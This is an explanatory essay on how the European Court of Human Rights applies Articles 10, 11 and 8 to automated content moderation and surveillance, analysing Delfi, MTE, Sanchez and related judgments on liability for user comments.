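# Freedom of expression and association under automated moderation and surveillance: the case law of the European Court of Human Rights

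## The Convention's tests and the automated systems they meet

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe (an organisation separate from the European Union). Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, and Article 11 protects freedom of assembly and association. The text mentions cinemas, broadcasters and trade unions, but not software. Over the past fifteen years or so, however, people have complained to the Court about programs that filter comments, block websites, rank videos, recognise faces and search private messages.

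The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, its legal and administrative staff, wrote in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Court had so far had little occasion to deal with AI. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerns AI as such. The law here therefore consists mostly of general tests, some of them decades old, which judges apply to new automated systems.

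### Who can complain, and about whom

Under Article 34 of the Convention, any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals can apply to the Court if they claim that a state has violated their rights. The Court Registry's guide to the case law, *Guide sur l’article 10 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2026), notes that Article 10 covers "everyone", including companies that trade for profit. A platform can therefore be an applicant, but it can never be the respondent, because only states signed the treaty and accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If a platform deletes a post under its own rules, the author can argue in Strasbourg only that the state failed to protect them. Every applicant must first use up the remedies in the national courts, then apply within four months of the final national decision.

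The applicant must also be a victim, which can be hard to show when a measure affects a whole service. In Cengiz and Others v. Turkey (2015), academics complained that a court order had blocked YouTube. The order did not target them, but the Court accepted them as victims because they used the site actively and had no equivalent. In Akdeniz v. Turkey (2014), the Court rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music sites, holding that suffering the indirect effects of a block, like every other user in the country, was not enough.

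Article 46 obliges a state that loses a case to comply with the judgment, which usually means paying any compensation the Court has awarded, undoing the harm to the applicant as far as possible, and changing the law or practice that caused the violation. The Court cannot strike down a national statute or order a platform to restore a video. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, supervises compliance. Russia, the respondent in several of the leading technology cases, ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. The Court still decides complaints about events before that date, but Russia no longer carries out the judgments.

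### The two articles

Under Article 10, everyone may hold opinions and may share and receive information and ideas, and public authorities must not interfere. Since Handyside v. the United Kingdom (1976), the Court has held that this freedom covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. The Court also reads "expression" broadly, and held in Melike v. Turkey (2021) that it includes clicking a "Like" button.

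Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and association with others. The distinction between Articles 10 and 11 is roughly between acting alone and acting together. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the Court examines both a one-person demonstration and a call on social networks to attend a demonstration under Article 10, taking the principles of Article 11 into account where they fit. If automated moderation removes an invitation to a march, the case therefore falls under Article 10, even though the organisers lose an assembly.

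The second paragraphs of Articles 10 and 11 permit restrictions under the same conditions, but the permitted reasons differ slightly. Both include national security, public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of health, morals and the rights of others. Article 10 adds territorial integrity, reputation, confidential information and the authority of the judiciary.

### How the tools work

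A **word list** is the simplest tool. A program compares the words of a post with the terms on the list and blocks or holds the post if any match. It misses misspelled insults and also catches news reports that quote insults.

**File matching** finds copies of pictures and videos that somebody has already judged unlawful. A service computes a short code (a hash) from each of these files and compares it with the code of each new upload. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so services often use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses the image. Matching cannot assess a new picture or distinguish a propagandist's upload from a journalist's upload of the same clip.

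A **classifier** can assess new material. Developers give the program many examples that people have labelled lawful or unlawful, and training adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels. It then gives each new post a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold for removal. A lower threshold catches more unlawful posts but also removes more lawful ones. If a site receives a million comments a month and 1% are unlawful, a classifier that catches 90% of the unlawful comments and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones will remove 9,000 comments correctly and 9,900 by mistake, so more than half of the removed comments will be lawful. Word lists, file matching and classifiers are all forms of automated filtering, meaning software that detects and blocks or removes content.

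A **recommender system** selects what each user sees. It typically picks a few hundred items from a very large collection, predicts how likely the user is to watch, click or share each one, and sorts them accordingly. The operator can also demote a post, which means lowering its score so that few people see it, while leaving it online.

**Facial recognition** software locates a face in an image, turns it into a list of numbers and measures how close those numbers are to the ones it has stored. If they are close enough, it reports a match. Live facial recognition compares faces on camera with a watchlist in real time. Police can also search stored images days or months later.

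A **selector** is a search term such as a phone number or an email address. In bulk interception, an intelligence agency collects large flows of communications and uses selectors to pull out the messages it wants to examine.

Only some of these systems are AI as the Council of Europe's human rights committee defines it in the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, unlike simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. A trained classifier therefore counts as AI, but the word filter in Delfi v. Estonia does not. The distinction matters less in the Court's case law than one might expect, because the Convention's tests concern what a state did to somebody's rights, whatever tool was used.

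### The three-part test, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a media regulator orders a discussion site to run a classifier over every comment and to delete within an hour any that score above 0.8 for "harmful content". A legal duty to check everything users post is called a general monitoring obligation. The software deletes a user's comment accusing the local police of taking bribes. The user loses in the national courts and applies to the European Court of Human Rights.

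The Court first asks whether there was an interference, meaning a state act that limits a Convention right and so needs justification. Here there clearly was one, because the site acted on a public authority's instructions. If the site had bought the same classifier on its own initiative, the user could not point to an interference by the state and would need the argument from positive obligations described below.

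Once there is an interference, the state has to get through all three parts of the test.

**Prescribed by law.** The regulator must act under a law that is accessible, is clear enough for people to foresee its consequences, and contains safeguards against abuse. States lose on this test more often than a newcomer might expect. In Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary (2020), the authorities fined a satirical party for an app on which voters could share anonymous photographs of their ballot papers. They relied on a principle that people must exercise rights in accordance with the purpose of those rights, and the Court held that the party could not have foreseen this use of it. In Alexandru Pătraşcu v. Romania (2025), the national courts held an opera blogger liable for comments that others had left on his Facebook page. The Court required a particularly precise law for that kind of liability,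 but found only very general provisions, which the Romanian courts had read differently at each of three levels.

In the invented regulator's case, users cannot tell from the words "harmful content" which comments are forbidden, and a score of 0.8 helps them even less. The regulator could reply that the score only finds comments that a clearer provision already bans, which would help if such a provision existed. These cases do not decide whether a state must also publish the threshold or the error rate, but their reasoning suggests that a precise algorithm cannot make up for a vague statute.

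The requirements are stricter if the software blocks a comment before anyone can read it, because this is a prior restraint. The Court does not rule out such measures, but since Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey (2012) it has required a particularly strict legal framework, with tight limits on the scope of the ban and effective review by a court. Review may be useless if it comes too late, for example when the blocked comment invites people to an event that is already over. Kablis v. Russia (2019) concerned online calls to attend an unauthorised public event, and the Court held that a judge must be able to review the block before the event takes place.

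**Legitimate aim.** The state must pursue one of the aims listed in the second paragraph of the article. The regulator will cite the prevention of crime or the rights of others, and the Court will probably accept that aim. Governments seldom fail this test because the listed aims are broad.

Most of the argument concerns whether the restriction was **necessary in a democratic society**. The Court asks whether the restriction met a "pressing social need", whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons, and whether the measure was proportionate. In assessing proportionality, it considers factors including the severity of any penalty and whether a milder measure would have been enough.

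Avagyan v. Russia (2025) shows how much this inquiry depends on the facts of each case. The Russian authorities penalised the applicant for knowingly spreading false information after she wrote on Instagram that there were no COVID-19 cases in her region. The Court noted that her account had few followers and mainly advertised a manicure salon, that another user had quickly rebutted the claim, and that she was really complaining about a lack of official transparency. The Russian courts had not given adequate reasons for finding that she intended to deceive, and the Court found a violation.

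The hypothetical order would probably fail an inquiry like that. Nobody looked at the context of the comment about the police, or at who might have read it. If the error rate resembles the one worked out above, the regulator must also explain why it needed a measure that deletes more lawful comments than unlawful ones, when it could have required a person to check each flagged comment before removal. Reviewers would need to read only the 18,900 comments that the classifier in the example flags each month, which weakens the regulator's best argument, that people cannot read a million comments a month.

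The same test applies under Article 11, and a single measure sometimes violates both Article 10 and Article 11. The European Court of Human Rights' *Defending media pluralism and the democratic process in challenging times* (2026), another Registry paper, summarises Kobaliya and Others v. Russia (2024), which concerned the law for designating organisations, media and individuals as "foreign agents". The Court found the criteria vague, the reasons inadequate and the penalties manifestly disproportionate, and it found violations of both articles.

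The order of the steps affects how useful a judgment is as a precedent. If the law is too vague, the Court can find for the applicant on that ground alone, as it did in Pătraşcu, without deciding whether a better-drafted version of the same measure would be acceptable.

### Margin of appreciation, positive obligations and chilling effect

The Court leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, and how much depends on what they restricted. In C8 (Canal 8) v. France (2023), which concerned television entertainment, the margin was wide. In Bouton v. France (2022) it was narrow because the applicant had protested bare-chested in a Paris church against the Catholic position on abortion, a matter of public interest. The French courts had given her a suspended prison sentence, which the Court found unjustified. Under Article 11 the margin is narrow when the authorities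 object to the demonstrators' views and wider when they punish people for deliberately blocking traffic. The invented regulator set the same threshold for a comment accusing the police of corruption, where the margin would be narrow, as for an advert for shoes, where it would be wider.

Positive obligations are duties on the state to act to protect a right, including against private parties. The Court has recognised them mainly in employment and journalism, according to its guide on Article 10. In Melike, the "Like" button case, for example, a ministry dismissed an employee under private-law rules because of posts she had liked, and the Court found that the Turkish courts had not protected her adequately. In Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy (2012), a company held a national television licence, but for years the state did not allocate it the frequencies it needed to broadcast.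 The Court held that Italy had failed to create a legal framework that guaranteed media pluralism.

The Court limits these duties by weighing the general interest against the individual's, taking account of a state's priorities and resources, and declining to impose an impossible or excessive burden. Positive obligations are still the main basis for bringing a complaint about a platform's own moderation under the Convention.

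A chilling effect occurs when fear of a sanction or of being watched deters lawful speech or assembly. The Court uses the idea mostly when it assesses necessity. In Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary (2018), national law made a news site automatically liable for a hyperlink to a defamatory interview on YouTube. The Court reasoned that publishers would stop linking to pages they could not control. The Court does not always assume such an effect. In Boronenkov v. Ukraine, a man held a banned rally for the full four hours he had planned and was then fined 39 euros, and the Court saw no deterrent effect.

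Judges can reason about how people will respond to fines and liability rules because these are visible, but it is harder to reason about how people respond to surveillance. *How does digital and AI-driven surveillance impact assembly and association rights?*, by the civic freedoms NGO ECNL, argues that facial recognition, and secrecy about where the authorities use it, make people less willing to protest. This is plausible, but it is difficult to produce evidence of the people who stayed at home, and they would also struggle to show that they are victims.

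### Why surveillance cases so often fall under Article 8

Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, subject to a similar three-part test. If the police photograph a protester and keep a file on them, but let them speak and march freely and do not fine them, it is hard to identify a limit on expression or assembly. The protester can much more easily challenge the file itself under Article 8. The Court has held that monitoring someone in a public place can come within that article once a systematic or permanent record of the data exists, and the applicant does not have to prove that anything deterred them.

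In Catt v. the United Kingdom (2019), the police had kept data on a peaceful demonstrator in a national database on extremism, for at least six years before any scheduled review. The Court objected to the lack of effective safeguards for deleting data that revealed political opinions, which deserve heightened protection, and found a violation of Article 8.

The Registry's 2024 paper discusses Catt in its chapter on freedom of expression, alongside Glukhin v. Russia, a case about the use of facial recognition on a protester. This placement fits the subject but can mislead, because when the Court has found a violation of Article 8, it often sees no need to examine the same facts under Article 10 or 11. A ruling like Catt helps protesters in practice and is good evidence of how the judges think about political data, but it is not a holding about freedom of assembly.

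### How much weight each source carries

The Grand Chamber, which sits with seventeen judges, has the most authority. It hears a case when a Chamber relinquishes it, or when a party requests a referral within three months of a Chamber judgment and a panel of five judges accepts the request. Chambers of seven judges decide most of the cases that raise new issues. Their judgments bind the respondent state once final, and later Chambers normally follow them, but the Grand Chamber can depart from them. Committees of three judges apply settled case law, and their judgments are final immediately. Committee judgments add little to the law, but they show that the Court regards a point as settled.

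When the Court declares an application inadmissible, it does not find a violation. Some of these decisions, including Akdeniz and Boronenkov, are still useful because the judges explain their reasoning. Separate opinions, in which individual judges dissent or add their own reasons, have no legal force but are worth reading for the arguments that the majority heard and did not adopt.

The Registry's guides are summaries, and each carries a notice that it does not bind the Court. Recommendations of the Committee of Ministers do not bind states either. In CM/Rec(2020)1, on algorithmic systems, the Committee asks governments to review their laws on the design and use of such systems and to make sure that private developers respect human rights. This recommendation could still matter in a judgment. The European Court of Human Rights paper on AI points out that the Court decides each case in the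 light of the European standards at the time, and a recommendation is evidence of those standards.

### What the guides contain on algorithms and AI

The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10* and *Article 11* pages both date the current guides to 28 February 2026.

The 171-page Article 10 guide has a chapter on the internet (paragraphs 682 to 747) that covers news portals, hyperlinks, the "right to be forgotten", social networks, website blocking and internet access for prisoners. The chapter does not mention algorithms or AI. It summarises Delfi and Sanchez v. France as cases about liability for other people's comments and leaves out the discussion of filtering in both. Its most closely related material concerns search engines and a website that became unreachable automatically because it shared an address with a blocked one. The guide also deliberately omits the cases in which the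 Court refused protection altogether under Article 17, the ban on abusing Convention rights. The Registry covers those cases in a separate guide, which anyone interested in filters for hate speech will also need.

There is even less for Article 11. The August 2024 edition of the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l’article 11 de la Convention européenne des droits de l’homme* (2025) has a heading for chilling effect in its table of contents, but none for surveillance, facial recognition or any other technology.

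In Verfassungsblog, Judge Bårdsen predicts that the Court will address AI case by case, building on its existing case law, rather than produce a general code. Bårdsen expects the Grand Chamber to be involved through either individual complaints or advisory opinions. The highest courts of some member states can request these opinions while a case is pending before them.

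## Delfi v. Estonia: a word filter and a news portal's liability

The European Court of Human Rights' first case about liability for readers' comments, *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), depended partly on a word filter. The applicant, Delfi, was one of Estonia's largest news portals. It published up to 330 articles and received about 10,000 comments a day. Most comments were written under pseudonyms, and all of them went online automatically, without anyone at the company reading them first.

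Delfi had some safeguards. Software deleted any comment that contained the stem of certain obscene words (the part that stays the same when the ending changes). Readers could also click a button to mark a comment as *leim*, an Estonian word for an insulting or hateful message, and Delfi would take it down. Someone who felt defamed could write to the company directly.

On 24 January 2006 Delfi published an article about a ferry company that had destroyed a planned ice road. Ice roads are public roads that cross the frozen sea to Estonia's islands in winter. The article drew 185 comments in two days. About twenty of them threatened or abused L., the company's main shareholder. One recited antisemitic stereotypes and told L. to burn in L.'s own ship, and others called for a lynching.

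The comments stayed up for about six weeks. On 9 March L.'s lawyers asked Delfi to remove them and pay 500,000 kroons (about 32,000 euros). Delfi removed them the same day but refused to pay, and L. sued. The Estonian courts eventually awarded 5,000 kroons, or 320 euros.

The first court to hear the case sided with Delfi, relying on the Estonian version of the EU's e-commerce directive. Under that law, a company that merely stores what users post is not liable if it removes unlawful material once it knows about it. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2009. It treated Delfi as a publisher of the comments, alongside the people who wrote them, because Delfi invited comments, earned more from advertising when there were more of them, and could delete them, which the commenters could not. Delfi complained to Strasbourg under Article 10, and the Grand Chamber held by fifteen votes to two that there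 had been no violation.

### What the Court said about the filter

The Estonian Supreme Court had written that Delfi should have prevented the comments from appearing, and also that it should have removed them afterwards on its own initiative. The Grand Chamber assumed that removal "without delay" after publication would have been enough to avoid liability. Four judges in the majority argued in a separate opinion that if Estonian law had required Delfi to prevent publication, the portal would in practice have had to check every comment beforehand, and the outcome "might have been different".

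The Court then asked whether Delfi had mechanisms capable of filtering out hate speech and incitement to violence. It accepted that the company had not wholly neglected its duty to avoid harming others, and that the word filter may sometimes have been useful. But it gave more weight to the fact that the filter "failed to filter out odious hate speech and speech inciting violence", which limited Delfi's ability to remove the comments quickly. The Court thought these comments were easy to recognise because most contained no sophisticated metaphors, hidden meanings or subtle threats. It attributed their six weeks online to the filter's failure.

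This counted heavily against Delfi, but only as part of one factor among four. In its conclusion, the Court cited the insufficiency of Delfi's measures as a whole and did not single out the filter. It did not hold that a news portal must run a filter, or that a better one would have spared Delfi liability. A moderator who deleted the comments on the first evening would also have met the standard. The judgment permitted Estonia to make portals liable but did not oblige any state to do so.

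The reasoning about cause and effect is not very convincing. A list of vulgar words cannot detect a threat made of ordinary words, such as the comment urging "[L.] into the oven". Another of the twenty comments plays on an Estonian saying about slaughtering rams at Michaelmas, which the Court explained in a footnote. Several others are full of swear words, at least in English translation, and the Court does not explain why the filter missed them. The more direct cause of the delay is that nobody at Delfi looked at the thread for six weeks. The four concurring judges wrote that ignorance for so long "almost amounts to wilful ignorance".

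### The other factors, and the sites the Court left out

The Court took its four factors from the 2013 Chamber judgment in the same case: the context of the comments, the measures the portal took, whether the commenters could be held liable instead, and the consequences for the portal.

On context, the Court accepted that the article was balanced and contained no offensive language. But Delfi's business weighed against it, because the company ran a professional, commercial portal that sought as many comments as possible, set the rules for them and kept the technical ability to delete them.

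The Court recognised that anonymity protects commenters from reprisals and helps ideas circulate. But Estonians who had tried to trace commenters through their IP addresses had mixed results, and Delfi had done nothing to make tracing easier. The Court therefore saw good reason to let L. sue the portal. Judge Boštjan Zupančič agreed with the result but would have gone much further. He thought it "completely unacceptable" for a portal to publish anonymous comments at all.

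The consequences for Delfi were mild. The company paid 320 euros in damages, and Estonian courts awarded none for this kind of harm in later cases. Delfi hired moderators but kept its business model, including anonymous comments.

The Court limited its ruling to large, commercially run news portals that publish their own articles and invite readers to comment on them. It said the case did not concern discussion forums where users choose the topics, social media platforms that offer no content of their own, or people who run a website or blog as a hobby. These exclusions do not give such sites immunity. The Court later applied the Delfi factors to a non-profit association and a small blog, mostly to their advantage. The duties of the largest platforms came up in Google v. Russia.

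Delfi had also warned of a conflict with EU law, which forbids states to impose a general monitoring obligation on hosts. The Court avoided the problem by leaving it to the Estonian courts to decide whether Delfi was a mere host. They had found that it was not, so the ban did not protect it.

### The dissent and the majority's answer

Judges András Sajó and Nona Tsotsoria dissented. They borrowed the idea of "collateral censorship" from Jack Balkin, an American law professor. It occurs when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech and the first party has the power to block that speech. The blocker can be held liable for leaving up something unlawful, while a wrongful deletion mostly harms the speaker. The blocker will therefore delete too much, without any procedure resembling a trial.

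This incentive can be strong. Suppose that a comment has a probability *p* of being unlawful, and that the portal loses *L* if it leaves up an unlawful comment and *c*, in readers and goodwill, if it deletes a lawful one. Deleting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*L* + *c*). If *c* is a hundredth of *L*, the portal minimizes its expected loss by deleting every comment that has more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. Among comments close to that threshold, it could delete up to 99 lawful ones for each unlawful one.

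The dissenters also rejected the distinction between preventing publication and removing comments without delay. A portal that must delete comments immediately, before anyone has complained, has to supervise them around the clock. They called this strict liability, "in no sense different from blanket prior restraint", and predicted that many sites would close their comment sections. They noted that most Council of Europe states made liability depend on actual knowledge of the unlawful comment.

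They complained that the Court had heard no expert evidence on the filter. It had not asked whether Delfi's software was state of the art, or whether a portal with such software could still be liable. They also asked why L. and the ferry company, the subject of a prominent article, had not reported the comments sooner.

The majority replied that a duty on a large portal to limit hate speech and incitement "can by no means be equated to 'private censorship'", because people have ample opportunities to make themselves heard online. This answer is weak if every other commercial site faces the same liability. The majority's argument about victims is better. Hate speech against a group may have no individual victim to report it, and a threatened person cannot watch the whole internet, whereas a large company can watch its own pages.

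The majority could also point out that 320 euros makes *L* small, in the terms used above, and that commenting on Delfi did not collapse afterwards. The site received 190,000 comments in August 2009 and about 300,000 a month in 2013. Its moderators deleted about 8% of comments in 2009, mainly spam and irrelevant remarks, and 7 to 10% in 2013. These figures count against the prediction that portals would close their comment sections. They are weaker evidence about over-deletion, because both deletion rates date from after the Supreme Court's ruling and do not show how many of the deleted comments were lawful.

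The dissenters also argued that Delfi could not have foreseen its liability, partly because the Estonian courts had used a different legal theory at each of three levels. Ten years later, in Pătraşcu v. Romania, the Court found a violation on very similar grounds.

### MTE and the limits of forethought

The Court applied the Delfi factors less than eight months later in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016), or MTE. MTE, an association of Hungarian internet content providers, had published an opinion criticising two property websites that let people advertise free for thirty days and then charged them without notice. Index.hu, a large commercial news portal, reproduced it. Commenters called the websites "rubbish" and the company behind them sly, and one wrote that people like this should "go and shit a hedgehog".

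The company sued without first asking anyone to remove the comments. Both sites deleted them as soon as they learned of the lawsuit, but the Hungarian courts still found the sites liable. They reasoned that anyone who lets readers comment takes on "objective" liability for unlawful comments, regardless of fault. Prompt removal could affect only the amount of compensation.

The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. The comments were offensive but not clearly unlawful. They expressed opinions on a matter of public interest, partly out of frustration at having been tricked, and their vulgar style was common enough online to reduce their impact. The target was a company, whose commercial reputation lacks the moral dimension of a person's. The Hungarian courts had considered none of this, nor had they asked whether the company could have pursued the commenters.

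Hungary pointed out that the sites had paid no damages, only court fees. The small award in Delfi had helped Estonia's case, but here the Court was more concerned that the liability rule itself could lead a portal to close its comment section. It saw a possible chilling effect, especially for a non-commercial site like MTE's.

The Hungarian courts had held that sites which allow unfiltered comments should expect some of them to break the law. In the judgment's best-known phrase, the Court said that this required "excessive and impracticable forethought". The phrase makes most sense as an objection to liability that rests only on this general expectation, whatever the site did once a particular comment appeared. Taken literally, it would be a strange objection, because a large portal can easily predict that it will soon receive an unlawful comment, even though it cannot know which one it will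 be. Delfi reported that less than 0.5% of its comments in August 2009 were defamatory, which could still mean several hundred in a month.

### When the victim complains

In the next two cases, the people insulted in the comments complained under Article 8 that their national courts should have held the website liable. The rulings therefore concern private life, not Article 10. They are still useful here because the Court gives the two rights equal respect and says that the outcome should not depend on which side brings the case.

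In *Pihl v. Sweden* (2017), a small non-profit blog wrongly accused a man of involvement in a Nazi party, and an anonymous commenter called him a "hash-junkie". The blog removed the post and the comment the day after he objected, and apologised. The comment had been up for about nine days. He sued for a symbolic one krona and lost, because the Swedish statute on electronic bulletin boards required operators to remove certain kinds of content, such as agitation against an ethnic group, but not defamation.

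The Court declared his complaint inadmissible. It stressed that the comment was neither hate speech nor incitement to violence, that few people were likely to read it, and that the blog acted quickly once he complained. It repeated the point about excessive forethought, even though the association received an email whenever someone posted a comment and could have checked each one. It added that the association might have been liable under Swedish law if the comment had been more severe. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Pihl v Sweden* (2017) criticises the Court in its title for an "unhelpful preoccupation with hate speech".

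*Høiness v. Norway* (2019), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a forum on the financial news site Hegnar Online. The forum was among the largest of its kind in Norway, with more than 200,000 comments a month, so size cannot explain the decision. Users did not have to register, and three anonymous comments about a well-known lawyer, Mona Høiness, were crudely sexual. Two had been online for nine and eleven days when her counsel emailed the site, which deleted them within minutes. A moderator found and deleted the third before her counsel complained about it.

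Høiness had some good arguments. The site's owner had received a copy of her counsel's letter about the first two comments more than a week before they were removed, although the letter was formally part of a complaint against another of his publications. The Norwegian press complaints body also found that the editors should have deleted the comments immediately. The national courts nevertheless rejected her claim for compensation, and the Strasbourg Court unanimously found no violation of Article 8, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

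According to Irish Legal News' *Refusal to impose civil liability on forum host for vulgar comments*, the Court noted that the forum did not appear to be a continuation of the site's articles, and that the site had moderators and "warning buttons" for readers. Delfi had a similar button, but at the time it had no dedicated moderators, and it invited readers to comment at the end of each of its articles. The law firm Wiggin emphasises the more general reason that the Norwegian courts had reviewed all the relevant issues and stayed within their margin of appreciation. An equally careful Norwegian judgment awarding Høiness a modest sum might well have survived review too.

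In Jezior v. Poland (2020), the Court found a violation of Article 10. A candidate in a local election ran a blog on which anonymous users accused the mayor of wrongdoing. He removed the comments when he noticed them, but the Polish courts held him liable. A Committee decided the case, so the Court evidently regarded the principles from MTE as settled by then, at least for a small site that reacts promptly.

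### Can the gravity of the speech reconcile Delfi and MTE?

Judge Egidijus Kūris, concurring in MTE, thought the judgment was consistent with Delfi because the Hungarian comments did not incite violence or amount to hate speech. He warned internet companies not to use the MTE judgment as a shield against liability. McCully (2016), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, identifies the same distinction but asks whether the Court went far enough to protect speech online. The seven judges in MTE included the two who had dissented in Delfi and two from its majority, so judges on both sides of the earlier case could accept the result.

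The liability rules also differed. The Grand Chamber read Estonian law as allowing Delfi to escape liability by deleting the comments quickly, whereas nothing Index.hu did after publication could have helped it. This difference might have been enough to decide MTE, but the Court gave more weight to the seriousness of the comments. It said a notice-and-take-down system could have protected Index.hu because the case involved no hate speech or threats.

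The gravity of a comment works well enough as a test for judges, who have the comment in front of them. The state may punish a portal for not removing plain hate speech unprompted, but the portal can usually wait for a complaint if a comment is merely insulting. A portal that receives 10,000 comments a day does not know which one is hateful until a person or software has checked them. Delfi therefore requires portals to search their comments, and MTE does not remove the need to do so.

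The portal may not have to search every comment. The Court pointed out that Delfi displayed the number of comments on each article, so its editors could easily find the most active discussions. The portal's daily figures imply an average of roughly 30 comments per article, and the ferry article had about six times as many. Checking the most active discussions first would have been a reasonable way to find the threats against L., which is the best reply to the claim that the judgment imposes general monitoring. But this method would not find a threat in a discussion with few comments, and the Court did not say whether a portal would be liable for missing it.

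Human moderators can also read only a limited number of comments. In 2013 Delfi had five employees to moderate about 300,000 comments a month, or roughly ten seconds per comment if they did nothing else during working hours. A portal in that position will rely on readers' reports or on software, and under the Delfi judgment, waiting for reports may not be enough for hate speech.

The software then has to distinguish between the two cases. A filter based on a list of vulgar words would delete the hedgehog comment, which the Court was prepared to tolerate, and keep the one about the oven, which was presumably among those it considered hate speech. Adding "oven" to the list would mostly delete comments about cooking. A trained classifier that processes the whole thread should do better, because it can connect the oven to the earlier comment calling L. a Jew. But even judges find some comments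 difficult to classify. The Delfi dissenters doubted that "a good man lives a long time, a shitty man a day or two" advocates violence, and the majority never said which of the twenty comments did.

The portal's choice of threshold matters for comments like that, and it has a stronger incentive to delete them than to keep them. Under Delfi it may be liable for hate speech that it misses, while none of these cases makes it liable for deleting a lawful insult. The gravity of the speech can reconcile the two judgments as decisions about liability after the fact, but it does much less to protect the person who wrote the hedgehog comment, because a cautious portal would set its filter to delete it.

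Better software might reduce these mistakes, but it could also raise the standard courts expect portals to meet. The dissenters complained that the majority had never defined the appropriate level of care for Estonia in 2006. The Grand Chamber did not define it in Sanchez v. France (2023) either, although it called some automatic filtering desirable.

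## Sanchez v. France: the Court calls automatic filtering desirable

In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a politician's Facebook "wall", the page where his contacts could post, rather than a news portal's comment section. In 2011 Julien Sanchez was the far-right Front National's candidate for the French parliament in Nîmes and had chosen to make his wall public. On 24 October he used it to mock a rival, F.P., whose new website had failed to open on the promised day.

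About fifteen comments followed. S.B., who ran a hairdressing salon, complained that F.P. had turned Nîmes into Algiers, with a kebab shop and a mosque in every street and drug dealers and prostitutes in charge. S.B. also sent "kisses to Leilla", referring to F.P.'s partner, Leila T. L.R., an assistant on Sanchez's campaign, wrote about "drug trafficking run by the muslims" and people throwing stones at white people's cars.

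Leila T. read the comments the next morning and went straight to the salon. S.B. deleted his comment as soon as she left, and told Sanchez about the row later that day. On 27 October Sanchez asked visitors to be careful about what they wrote, but he deleted nothing. Investigators found L.R.'s comments still online on 6 December, six weeks after he posted them. The threats against L. stayed up on Delfi for about as long.

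French law calls someone who sets up an online space for discussion its "producer". A producer is criminally liable for an unlawful comment if they knew about it before it appeared, or if they fail to delete it promptly once they learn of it. The criminal court in Nîmes convicted Sanchez as producer, and S.B. and L.R. as accomplices, of inciting hatred or violence on religious grounds. It fined each of them 4,000 euros. The appeal court reduced Sanchez's fine to 3,000 euros, but he also had to pay Leila T. 1,000 euros in costs and, jointly with S.B., 1,000 euros in damages. The Grand Chamber held by thirteen votes to four that there had been no violation of Article 10.

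### A politician's duties

The Court used the four Delfi factors, although it accepted that Sanchez's wall was not comparable to a large commercial news portal. It relied instead on his role as a politician, because politicians influence voters. It also thought that racist speech does more harm during an election in a tense town. The Court did not blame Sanchez for his original post, which was inoffensive, or for opening his wall to the public. But it reasoned that anyone who opens a wall to the public must expect more abusive comments, and that Sanchez knew this better than most because he had run his party's internet strategy for seven years.

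The Court also recognised that the holder of a non-commercial Facebook account could not fully control the comments, and that monitoring a very popular account would take considerable resources. But it feared that exempting account holders altogether would encourage hate speech and disinformation. It therefore favoured "a sharing of liability between all the actors involved", with the degree of liability depending on each one's situation. A little-known private individual has fewer duties than a local candidate, who has fewer than a national politician.

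The Court did not explain how much of the burden belongs to Facebook. It had little opportunity to do so, because France prosecuted only the account holder and the two people who wrote the comments.

The small number of comments made the case much easier. Sanchez had told investigators that he had more than 1,800 Facebook friends who could post day and night, and that he could not read everything. At the hearing, the French government said that his post had attracted only about fifteen comments, and he did not dispute this. He looked at his wall every day, and S.B. had warned him that there was trouble. The penalty was far below the maximum of a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros, and it did not stop him from becoming mayor of Beaucaire in 2014.

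The same reasoning is harder to apply to popular accounts, because the people with the heaviest duties will often receive the most comments. The Slovak government, which intervened in the case, mentioned the mayor of a town of 5,000 people whose Facebook page had nearly 1.5 million interactions in 2021, or about 4,000 a day. Many were presumably likes, but a mayor in that position still could not read every comment. The Court said this problem did not arise in Sanchez's case, but an account holder who does face it will probably need software to filter comments.

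The judgment is least convincing on S.B.'s comment. The Court agreed that Sanchez could not have been expected to delete it faster than S.B. did, within a day. But it allowed the French courts to count the comment against Sanchez because the comments formed a continuing dialogue. Judge Georges Ravarani, dissenting, called this "intellectual acrobatics" and pointed out that only S.B.'s comment had mentioned Leila T., whom Sanchez had to compensate.

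The other three dissenters thought French law was too unclear. Judge Marko Bošnjak could find no earlier French case holding that a producer could be convicted alongside the author. Judges Krzysztof Wojtyczek and Andreas Zünd wanted account holders to receive a notice and a reasonable time to act before they could be liable. They feared that account holders would otherwise delete any comment they had doubts about. Judge Kūris voted with the majority but was not sure he would do so on different facts.

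### What the Court said about filtering

The best-known sentence is in paragraph 190, where the Court discusses the steps Sanchez took. It wrote that "a minimum degree of subsequent moderation or automatic filtering would be desirable" to identify clearly unlawful comments quickly and delete them within a reasonable time, even if no victim had complained. The Court added that either the host, in this case Facebook, or the account holder could do this.

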